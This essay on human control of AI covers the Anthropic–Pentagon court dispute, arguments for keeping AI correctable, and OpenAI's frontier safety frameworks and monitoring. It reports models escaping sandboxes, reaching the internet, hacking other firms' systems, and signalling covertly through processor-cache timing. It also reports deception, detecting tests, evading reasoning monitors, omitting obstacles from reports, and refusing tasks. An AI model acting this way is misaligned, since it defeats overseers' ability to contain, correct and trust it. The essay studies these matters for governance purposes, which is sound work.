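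They also looked at different technical risks. Lin found that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before approving it. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority in Washington saw enough risk in the fact that Anthropic trains the models and could in theory supply updates. The majority also cited occasions when Claude had refused tasks. One was at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic later resolved the problem. Testing makes mid-operation sabotage implausible, but it cannot reveal every request a model might refuse, so the majority's worry has some basis.

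On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence. In the meantime, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the exclusion as binding.

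### May a supplier say no to an elected government?

Voters can remove a president who fights a war badly, but they cannot remove Amodei. For this reason, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but may not become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two limits. If so, a company executive might have decided in the middle of a crisis what the armed forces could do, which supports Thayer's argument. If every leading developer insisted on the same terms, together they would be setting rules for the military that no one had voted for.

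In the supplier's defence, "lawful" means only that no law forbids something. Legislators wrote the surveillance laws before anyone could analyse a whole population's records cheaply, and they may take years to revise them. Until then, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few obstacles to a use that weakens the public's control over its government. Anthropic's refusal was also hardly a veto, since Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors to choose from.

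These two positions are more compatible than the dispute suggests. An elected government shouldn't have to accept a supplier's terms, and can buy elsewhere, as both Amodei and Judge Lin acknowledge. A supplier may refuse to sell for uses it considers wrong or unsafe. Neither principle justifies punishing a refusal by driving away the company's other customers. Keeping Claude out of other contractors' military products is easier to defend, because those products could bring in the limits the Pentagon had rejected. But Anthropic has a point when it argues that the ruling leaves American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but held that they made no difference.

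The ruling is also in tension with the idea that military AI should refuse to help with a coup. Such a refusal is a restriction that the developer builds into the model, and the majority allowed the Pentagon to treat that kind of restriction as a risk. A coup is illegal, so an "all lawful uses" clause would not oblige the model to assist. But whoever gave the order would insist that it was lawful, and a model that took their word for it would offer no protection against a coup.

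The public will have had very little say, whichever side wins in court. Amodei's policy essay has a better solution, which is to write the disputed terms into law. Congress could stop agencies from buying bulk data for domestic surveillance and ban fully autonomous weapons inside the country. It could also require such weapons to respond to court orders and legislation, perhaps by giving judges or a legal review panel an off switch. Citizens who disliked the result could then vote out the legislators responsible, which they can't do with the people who write a usage policy.

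### Two arguments for human control

All this matters only if people's control is worth having. One argument values self-determination for its own sake:

1. Some decisions shape the life that people share, such as what the law forbids and whom the police may watch.
2. The people who live under those decisions have a claim to make them.
3. That claim doesn't depend on making them well, just as adults may choose their own careers badly.
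4. An AI ruler would make the decisions in their place.
5. It would therefore wrong them, even if it decided better than they would.

The comparison with careers is the weak point, because someone who picks the wrong career mostly harms herself, while a majority that picks a bad health policy also harms children and everyone who voted against it. The claim to self-government therefore can't outweigh everything else. A supporter can accept this and still think self-government outweighs a moderate gain in efficiency, as Amodei does when he says people should not trade self-determination for such a gain.

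People might also vote to have an AI govern them. If they can dismiss it later, they are still in control and the fourth premise is false. Otherwise, they have used their self-determination to end it for themselves and everyone born afterwards.

The other argument values control because it allows people to correct errors:

1. Any ruler can make mistakes or pursue the wrong goals, however intelligent it is.
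2. The people who suffer from a mistake often notice it before the ruler does, or care more about it.
3. They can be sure of putting it right only if they can change the ruler's course without its consent.
4. So they should keep that power, at least until they have very good evidence that the ruler will correct itself.

Karl Popper made a similar case for democracy in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He cared less about who should rule than about whether citizens can remove bad rulers without bloodshed. This argument also has a weak premise, because people are not very good at spotting a machine's mistakes, as the radiologists misled by wrong suggestions showed. People might also overrule an AI that was right. But citizens don't need expertise to notice that they are hungry or that the police have taken their neighbours away. The power to correct is most valuable for large, lasting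 harms that the victims can recognise.

Control also has to belong to the right people. If only a chief executive can switch an AI off, errors that bother other people but not the executive may go uncorrected. This is a reason to spread control widely, which Pettit's test also requires.

### An AI ruler that governs well

Imagine that an AI has governed a country for thirty years. Nobody is poor, the courts are fair, and the AI answers every complaint patiently, but nobody can remove it.

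According to the self-determination argument, people ruled by an AI have lost something important even if it rules them well. They could not decide to become a more religious country, or a poorer and slower one, unless the AI agreed. Many people would happily accept that in exchange for safety and comfort, and it would be arrogant to call them all confused. Still, colonised peoples demanded self-rule without first having to prove that they would govern better. The comparison is imperfect because colonial rule was seldom benevolent, but few people now think that better administration would have justified it.

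The correction argument depends more on evidence. Thirty good years are strong evidence of how the AI handles ordinary problems, but much weaker evidence of how it would handle rare emergencies or whether its goals are slowly changing. The citizens could test the AI by asking it to accept a harmless decision that it considers a mistake, such as an ugly design for a town square. If it accepts, and would also step down when asked, it is closer to a civil servant than a ruler, and neither argument counts for much against it. If it refuses, the citizens have learned that any serious error would be permanent.

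So the correction argument applies even to this ruler, unless people can verify what it will do in situations they have not yet seen. Nobody can do that for today's models, let alone for a superintelligence. For now, the correction argument is therefore the stronger of the two, because even people who attach no special value to self-rule can accept it. If verification ever became reliable enough, the correction argument would no longer apply, and the claim to self-determination would be the only remaining objection to a benevolent AI ruler. People would then have to decide how much that claim is worth to them.

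### Whether controlling AI could wrong the AI

These arguments assume that controlling AI does not harm it. In *A new control problem?* (2022), the philosopher Sven Nyholm questions the assumption that more control is always better. Self-control is a virtue, but complete control over another person is wrong. Nyholm argues that wanting full control over a robot becomes more troubling the more the robot resembles a human being, at least because of what this symbolises. He is less worried about AI that people could regard as an extension of themselves, since controlling it might count as a form of self-control.

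Martin Vacek's reply, *Two remarks on the new AI control problem* (2023), proposes replacing complete control with "considerable" control, which is less objectionable and probably enough for safety. Vacek also denies that considerable control over another human being is wrong by default. It can be acceptable, or even preferable, when one party is responsible for another's actions or acts on another's behalf. Parents, for example, restrain small children partly because they are responsible for them.

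Vacek shows that control and respect can go together, but his reply leaves open how long such control may last. Children grow up and employees can resign, but an AI system can do neither, and its developer may have trained it to want the work it does. If some AI systems turn out to be conscious, considerable control over them could still be exploitation.

The objection is much weaker against refusing to let AI govern. Denying a person a dictatorship doesn't wrong them, so even an AI with full moral status would have no right to rule people. It might have a claim to decent treatment, and perhaps to some say in common decisions. Giving AIs a vote would cause serious trouble, however, because a developer can copy a model thousands of times. If each copy counted as a citizen, Pettit's requirement that everyone share control equally would give the most influence to whoever could afford the most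 computers.

MacAskill is open to giving AI systems some rights, including welfare protections and payment for their work. He thinks these rights would give them better treatment if they have moral status, and less reason to seize power. Pope Leo XIV is more worried about what such rights would do to human responsibility. In a July 2025 message to the United Nations' AI for Good summit, signed on his behalf by Cardinal Pietro Parolin, he said that responsibility for using AI ethically begins with those who develop, manage and oversee it, but that users share this responsibility. In October 2026, according to Catholic World News, he told a group of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, and that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. Foretek (2026) reports in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l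 Security Officials Back Anthropic* that Catholic theologians have also argued that church teaching supports Anthropic's position in the Pentagon case.

The pope's concern is realistic. A company whose AI was a legal person could blame the AI for an accident and let it go bankrupt. But this is an argument against making AI systems legally liable, not against protecting them. The law already forbids cruelty to dogs without holding dogs responsible for anything, and it could treat AI systems the same way while their owners remain responsible for what the systems do.

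### Later generations and today's mistakes

Another objection is that no generation controls its successors. Each hands the world to people who reject some of its values, and few people think the Victorians were wronged because their great-grandchildren had different values. If AI changes society in ways its makers would not have chosen, that might be one more change of this kind.

The comparison leaves out that children who reject their parents' values still inherit the power to govern themselves, which children born under an AI ruler that nobody can remove would never have. Thomas Jefferson, whom MacAskill quotes, wrote to James Madison that the earth "belongs always to the living generation", and argued that every law should therefore expire after 19 years. On this view, each generation has a right to control its own affairs but not those of its successors. That counts against an immortal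 ruler of any kind, and also against "control of the future" if that means deciding how people should live in two hundred years.

People who keep control may also use it badly. Slavery ended partly because enslaved people escaped and rebelled, so it might have lasted far longer if the slave-owning governments of 1800 had used tireless, perfectly obedient AI police. Today's societies probably have moral blind spots too, and AI could help them enforce injustices they don't recognize.

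To keep options open, MacAskill wants major new laws and institutions for AI to expire unless legislators renew them, for instance after 20 years. They could instead expire after a certain amount of computation, which would make sense if AI caused decades of change in a few months. He particularly recommends this for questions that people don't yet know how to answer, such as what rights AI systems should have and who may claim resources in space. Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network, set a precedent. Its founders began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

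MacAskill would also slow the fastest phase of AI progress, so that people have time to react before a choice becomes permanent. One way is for a single country or project to get so far ahead that it can pause without being overtaken. He acknowledges that this could create the concentration of power he fears, and prefers versions that divide power among several companies, a coalition of democracies or the whole world.

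Expiry dates have a similar problem, because somebody must be able to enforce them. Intelsat's members still had their own economies and armies when the interim agreements ended. A country that had handed its economy and defence to one AI project might have nothing left to bargain with when the project's mandate ran out. Outsiders would need some power that the project could not take from them. MacAskill suggests the chip supply chain as one source of such power, since Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan make essential parts of it and new factories take a long time to build. But that leverage would last only until the project could make its own chips.

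## Control through industry standards

Companies often agree on what careful work looks like before any law requires it. In AI, these industry standards are either formal standards, which committees draft and any organisation can adopt, or safety frameworks, which the leading developers write for themselves. Neither gives the public much control unless outsiders can check whether a company complies and the company loses something when it doesn't.

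### Formal standards

ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work. The organisation has to assign responsibility, assess risks, keep records, audit itself and correct the problems it finds, and an outside auditor can certify that it does. The certificate is weak evidence about any particular model, because a company could follow every procedure, document its decision and still run a dangerous test.

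The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, divides the work into four functions: "govern" means deciding who is responsible, "map" means establishing where a system will run and whom it could hurt, "measure" means testing it, and "manage" means acting on the results. Together they are close to a control loop, but NIST issues no certificates and companies are free to ignore the framework.

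Europe's standards will carry more legal weight. Once the European Commission accepts a standard and lists it in the EU's official journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching requirement of the AI Act. The Commission ordered these standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment only in October 2025. The EU has since postponed the requirements that the standards are meant to explain in detail, so no company has to meet them yet.

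AI development moves much faster than that. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) cites a University of Cambridge paper on how much of Anthropic's own AI research its models complete with only high-level supervision. The share rose from 1% to 26% in the five months to August.

The European standards also mostly concern "high-risk" uses such as hiring, and the EU relies on its Code of Practice for frontier models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under Californian and European law, lists ISO 42001 among the standards that inform its approach. But ISO 42001 doesn't specify when a model is too dangerous to train or release, and developers have decided that for themselves.

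### Thresholds in company frameworks

Under a company safety framework, if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company must have a specified safeguard in place before going further. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what these frameworks share, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests, and a promise to draw out a model's full abilities so that the tests don't understate them.

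OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomed its separate thresholds for releasing a model and for training it further. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* keeps a similar distinction. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with little or no human guidance, it can find unknown flaws in secure systems or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets.

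The company decides whether its model has crossed a risk threshold, and no government or outside body has to agree. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on the safeguards, then advises the leadership. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes similar arrangements at Google DeepMind, where internal councils approve response plans, and at Anthropic, which refers high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any such change and keep the overall risk from growing meaningfully.

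### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold in 2026

In December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had cyber capabilities at the next level up, Critical. The Hugging Face break-in was still under investigation at the time, but Astra had played no part in it. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and promised to let government agencies and safety organisations test the model. Altman still planned a general release because he didn't want to keep powerful models to "a chosen few", according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*.

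Ten days later the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputed this. A spokesperson told ETV Bharat that the team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The two accounts differ less than they seem to, since the Financial Times had also described senior staff moving to groups for particular risks. OpenAI chose a poor time to reorganise the assessors, weeks before their hardest decision, but it still reached an unwelcome conclusion about its own product.

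On 18 August OpenAI said the framework was no longer enough. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stricter rules and disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The largest planned training run stayed on hold.

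OpenAI had previously monitored mainly the work it considered riskiest, not every run in which a model could use tools. Under the new rules, detectors continuously monitor a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. A likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an alert to the staff responsible. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that this adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the models it monitors.

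Axios also reported that Anthropic argued its own guardrails prevented behaviour that might call for such a pause. That was hard to accept, because Anthropic had just disclosed that its models, too, had broken into other companies' systems during tests.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. Further evaluations had convinced OpenAI that, with suitable tools and access, Astra could find new security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without step-by-step human guidance.

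It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its framework, because it halted only part of Astra's development. OpenAI could reply that the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and that it had done so in the weeks after the break-in. That reading is defensible, but it means OpenAI wrote the detailed requirements when the model already existed, decided that they were strict enough, and then judged its own compliance. A threshold is much more useful if the company has decided in advance what it will do when a model reaches it.

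### The September pause and the central halt system

The new rules soon failed in practice. On 20 September a research model in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network settings and got limited access to the internet. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). That was five times as long as the month-old rule gave staff to rule out a false alarm. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October.

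During the pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes a statement from Jain that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, also reported higher levels of deception.

By November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Its system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, rates it Critical for cybersecurity too and describes alignment results mostly similar to those of the first Astra model, GPT-6 Astra. But Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the model had improved enough since GPT-6.1 or OpenAI had changed its standard for release.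 Still, holding back a nearly ready product is stronger evidence of good faith than any promise in a framework.

Training resumed without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages that agents can browse instead. OpenAI had its own agents attack the new defences, and they found ways to escape the virtual machines meant to isolate them. They also exchanged messages by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI fixed the flaws. These tests were worth doing, but they also suggest that a sandbox can only be trusted against attacks someone has thought to try.

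OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, its report of 18 November, describes Control Room, a system the company built to stop models faster. The system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It works inside the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own off switch. OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that model output stops if the system itself fails. The system would have helped a great deal on 20 September. It would have helped much less before the Hugging Face attack, because the 35 seconds begin only once somebody decides to intervene, and OpenAI did not stop the test until 55 days after its agents first reached the internet.

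### Safety cases

OpenAI also wants its researchers to show that a training run is safe before it continues, instead of waiting for an alarm. They can do this with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that AI developers use them to justify training a model as well as releasing it.

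OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new abilities emerge at each level, which makes a safety case harder to build for AI than for an aircraft or a reactor.

Four claims that the safety organisation Apollo Research is examining at OpenAI show what such an argument could look like:

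1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
4. The reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

If all four claims are true, OpenAI has good grounds for trusting the model, but recent evidence weakens the second and fourth. The second is weaker because a model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, as Mowshowitz points out. The fourth is weaker because GPT-6.2 Astra is also better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The third claim depends on the fourth, since a clean record means little if a model could misbehave without anyone noticing.

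### Letting outsiders look

A safety case is more convincing if someone other than its author has tried to find flaws in it. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, joined 21 other company scientists, academics and independent experts in asking policymakers to place auditors inside frontier AI companies and set "concrete safety requirements", PYMNTS reported. The following month, OpenAI's policy proposals, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, called for harmonised rules on transparency and for public institutions able to test models before release.

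Altman had gone further on 12 September. After Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the access its employees have, he promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations, which Mowshowitz (thezvi) examines in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly subvert their developers | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they speak to |
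| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

This is much less than an employee can see. Evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, and none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the agreements a retreat from Altman's pledge. They may hold a grudge, but the terms of the agreements support their criticism. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the company has the final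 say on much of what the evaluators investigate. The headline is too harsh, since METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run, and OpenAI cannot demand that Apollo remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

### Why a company might skip a safeguard

Even a sincere company has reasons to skip safeguards. Suppose skipping one gains the company 10, because it releases its model sooner, and loses it 4 through damage to its reputation. The net gain is 6, so the company skips the safeguard. Suppose a rule then adds a fine of 20, and inspectors have a 60% chance of catching the company. The expected fine is 0.6 × 20 = 12, which turns the gain of 6 into a loss of 6, so the company complies.

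The chance of detection matters as much as the size of the fine. With a fine of 20, inspectors must catch more than 30% of violations, because at 30% the expected fine is 0.3 × 20 = 6, which only cancels the gain. At 20% the expected fine is 4, and the firm skips again. Reputational losses also depend on detection, since a firm whose shortcut stays secret doesn't lose the 4. This is a strong argument for giving evaluators good access, even if they can't punish anyone.

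Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose there are two firms, and the 10 is business that one takes from the other. The table shows the result for the first firm:

| | Rival keeps the safeguard | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the safeguard | 0 | −10 |
| Firm skips it | +6 | −4 |

The firm does better by skipping the safeguard, whether or not its rival skips it too. The rival reasons the same way, so both skip it and each gets −4, when each would have got 0 if both had kept it. A common rule with an expected fine of 12 for skipping would reverse this. Skipping would then bring −6 if the rival kept the safeguard and −16 if it didn't, and keeping the safeguard would be better in either case.

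This explains why a company might want a rule that binds it. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). A rival that monitors its models less closely saves much of that extra 20% of computing power. The numbers are invented, however, and OpenAI's pauses show that they can be different in practice. Reputation is probably worth much more than 4 to a company that has just been in the news for hacking another one. It was worth less in May, when the public didn't know what OpenAI's agents were doing.

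### Making violations expensive without a new regulator

Like a fine, a higher insurance premium for firms that lack a safeguard could give them a reason to adopt it. A difference of more than 6 would make the example firm comply. Fire insurers have long priced buildings this way, using records of many fires, but AI insurers have few past losses to work from. A catastrophe could also cost more than they could pay.

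Large customers could refuse to buy from developers that don't meet a standard. Governments buy a lot of AI, so their purchasing rules could have a strong effect. But they can also use their purchasing power to demand that developers remove restrictions, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over 80 incidents that, in its attorney general's view, showed a "loss of control". Courts often ask whether a company took reasonable care, and a published standard can help them decide even if it was voluntary. But a company that writes a strict framework and breaks it may look worse in court than one that promised little, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Common standards would weaken that incentive because they would apply whatever a company had promised. Liability still has limits,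 since courts award damages only after the harm, and nobody could collect them after a catastrophe that destroyed the company or the courts.

Laws can also refer to standards. Legislators then set the goal and leave the technical details to experts, who can revise them without a new vote in parliament. Europe's experience shows that this can go wrong if the law is ready before the standards are.

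### Tiers of binding standards

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit led by Anthony Aguirre, proposed a stricter arrangement in 2025. It would sort AI systems by how strong they are in autonomy, generality and intelligence, and attach binding requirements to each tier:

| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on the use |
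| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | An approved safety and security plan | An approved safety case that guarantees a limit on risk, plus features such as a permanent off switch |
| 4 | Strong in all three and above a limit on computing power | Prohibited until countries agree to raise the limit | Prohibited |

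The limit is 10²⁷ calculations in training, or 10²⁰ per second when the model runs. This is very different from OpenAI's framework, because a public authority would decide whether the safety case is good enough for approval.

A model such as GPT-6.2 Astra would be in at least tier 3, and perhaps tier 4. But OpenAI says it cannot yet make safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation, and nobody else has shown that they can guarantee a limit on the risk from such a model. Tier 3 might therefore work as a ban for now. Supporters could reply that it should, since an aircraft doesn't fly if its maker can't show that it is safe. This reply is convincing for the most dangerous systems, but it depends heavily on what "strong" means. Computing power is easier to measure than autonomy or intelligence, but as methods improve, developers can get more ability from the same number of calculations.

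### How far standards put people in control

Under Chin and colleagues' definition, an entity in control must be able to set and change its goals. Companies can do this quickly with their own frameworks. OpenAI revised its framework in 2025 and announced another revision within 11 days of its first Critical warning. The public can't do the same, and committees that might act on its behalf take years. Binding tiers would let governments change the goal, if they could do so faster than the EU's committees.

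The last step of the control loop works best, now that OpenAI can stop a job in 35 seconds. Detecting danger is harder, partly because developers don't measure it in the same units. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. He did not set a first limit, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. OpenAI's scores, on a logarithmic scale where lower is better, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Its models began to solve long-standing problems in mathematics at around 0.76.

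OpenAI measures this on a sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. Other developers can't use that sample unless OpenAI shares it, and if OpenAI shared it, they could train on it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* adds that companies break text into different units, and that the measure may miss abilities gained in later training. A neutral body could hold a secret sample and test every company's models on it, but the units would still differ and the measure could still miss those later abilities.

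Standards give a developer more options than releasing a model or abandoning it. The developer can also hold back a release, cut a model's internet access or pause a single run. But if every developer adopts the same tests, they will all miss the same dangers. A common standard should therefore set the level of safety that companies must reach but let them check it in different ways.

The last condition is that subordinates' goals agree well enough with those of whoever is in charge. Outside evaluators make it harder for a company to pass a test with an unsafe model. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how that limits its conclusions, but the agreement doesn't let it stop the model's release.

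## Control through law, from disclosure to the power to block a release

Unlike an outside evaluator, a government can stop a model's release if the law gives it the power. Legislators have adopted or proposed five main kinds of power over frontier models, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What it means | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers publish their safety rules and test results | SB 53 (California), RAISE Act (New York) |
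| Incident reporting | Developers tell the authorities when something goes seriously wrong | SB 53, RAISE Act, EU AI Act |
| Mandatory testing | Developers must test their models or let others test them | EU AI Act, OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint |
| Blocking power | An authority can prevent, delay or reverse a release | EU AI Act, Anthropic's proposals, FRONTIER Act (a bill before Congress) |
| Licensing | Nobody may release a model without permission | No American or European law on frontier models |

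The stronger powers depend on the weaker ones, because an authority that knows nothing about a model has no grounds for blocking it. With blocking power, a developer may release its model unless the authority objects in time, so an overworked authority lets dangerous models through. Under licensing, the developer has to wait for permission, so an overworked authority holds up harmless models.

### What state and European laws require

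California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies on the two weakest powers. Large developers must publish their safety policies, disclose risk analyses, report safety incidents within 15 days and follow rules that protect whistleblowers, as The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* explains. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 are largely similar and cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, but a short deadline doesn't help if the law's definition leaves the incident out, as California's did with the Hugging Face break-in.

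Under these laws, developers decide whether to release a model. California can fine a company for breaking its own safety framework, but the company wrote that framework and can revise it. The law still matters, because a company that quietly dropped a published promise used to risk only its reputation.

In September 2026 California also began preparing for outside testing. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) describes two new laws. SB 813 directs a state agency to set criteria for recognising independent organisations that assess AI risks, but doesn't require developers to hire one. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers.

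The EU AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce the most serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice sets out how to do this. A company that signs it must write a safety framework, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before release, and usually bring in outside evaluators. It must report incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Companies may refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but must then show compliance with the Act in another way.

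The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. So on paper, Europe already has the blocking power that Americans are still debating. But a recall only applies to models on the European market, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was never released.

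The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, left these duties on frontier developers intact and on schedule. It did postpone the rules for high-risk uses, including Article 14's duty of human oversight, until at least December 2027, the National Law Review reported. A job applicant rejected by software, for example, will have to wait longer for protection.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American state bills and international rules repeatedly include the same measures, such as a written safety framework, public disclosure and risk assessment. So there is fairly broad agreement on what developers should write down, but much less on what should happen when a model turns out to be dangerous.

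### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Congress hasn't passed a law on frontier AI. The federal government relies instead on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which contains the full text, the process works like this:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and several departments develop a classified benchmark, a secret way of measuring how well a model can hack, and set a threshold.
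2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is over the threshold. If it is, it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer together choose these partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

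The order adds that none of this authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. It is also narrower than its reputation suggests. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking wouldn't qualify. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may happen well before the public release.

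An almost identical draft in May had allowed 90 days. The White House had invited AI executives to the signing, but Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, lobbied against the order overnight, and Trump called the signing off. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) notes that the clause ruling out licensing was already in the May draft, so the lobbying didn't produce it. Mondaq describes the shorter period as a compromise between officials worried about national security and those who oppose regulation.

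### The criteria, and who took part

The government finished its framework in August but kept it from the public. On 4 August, it presented a draft at the White House to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Google also attended, and the companies agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system.

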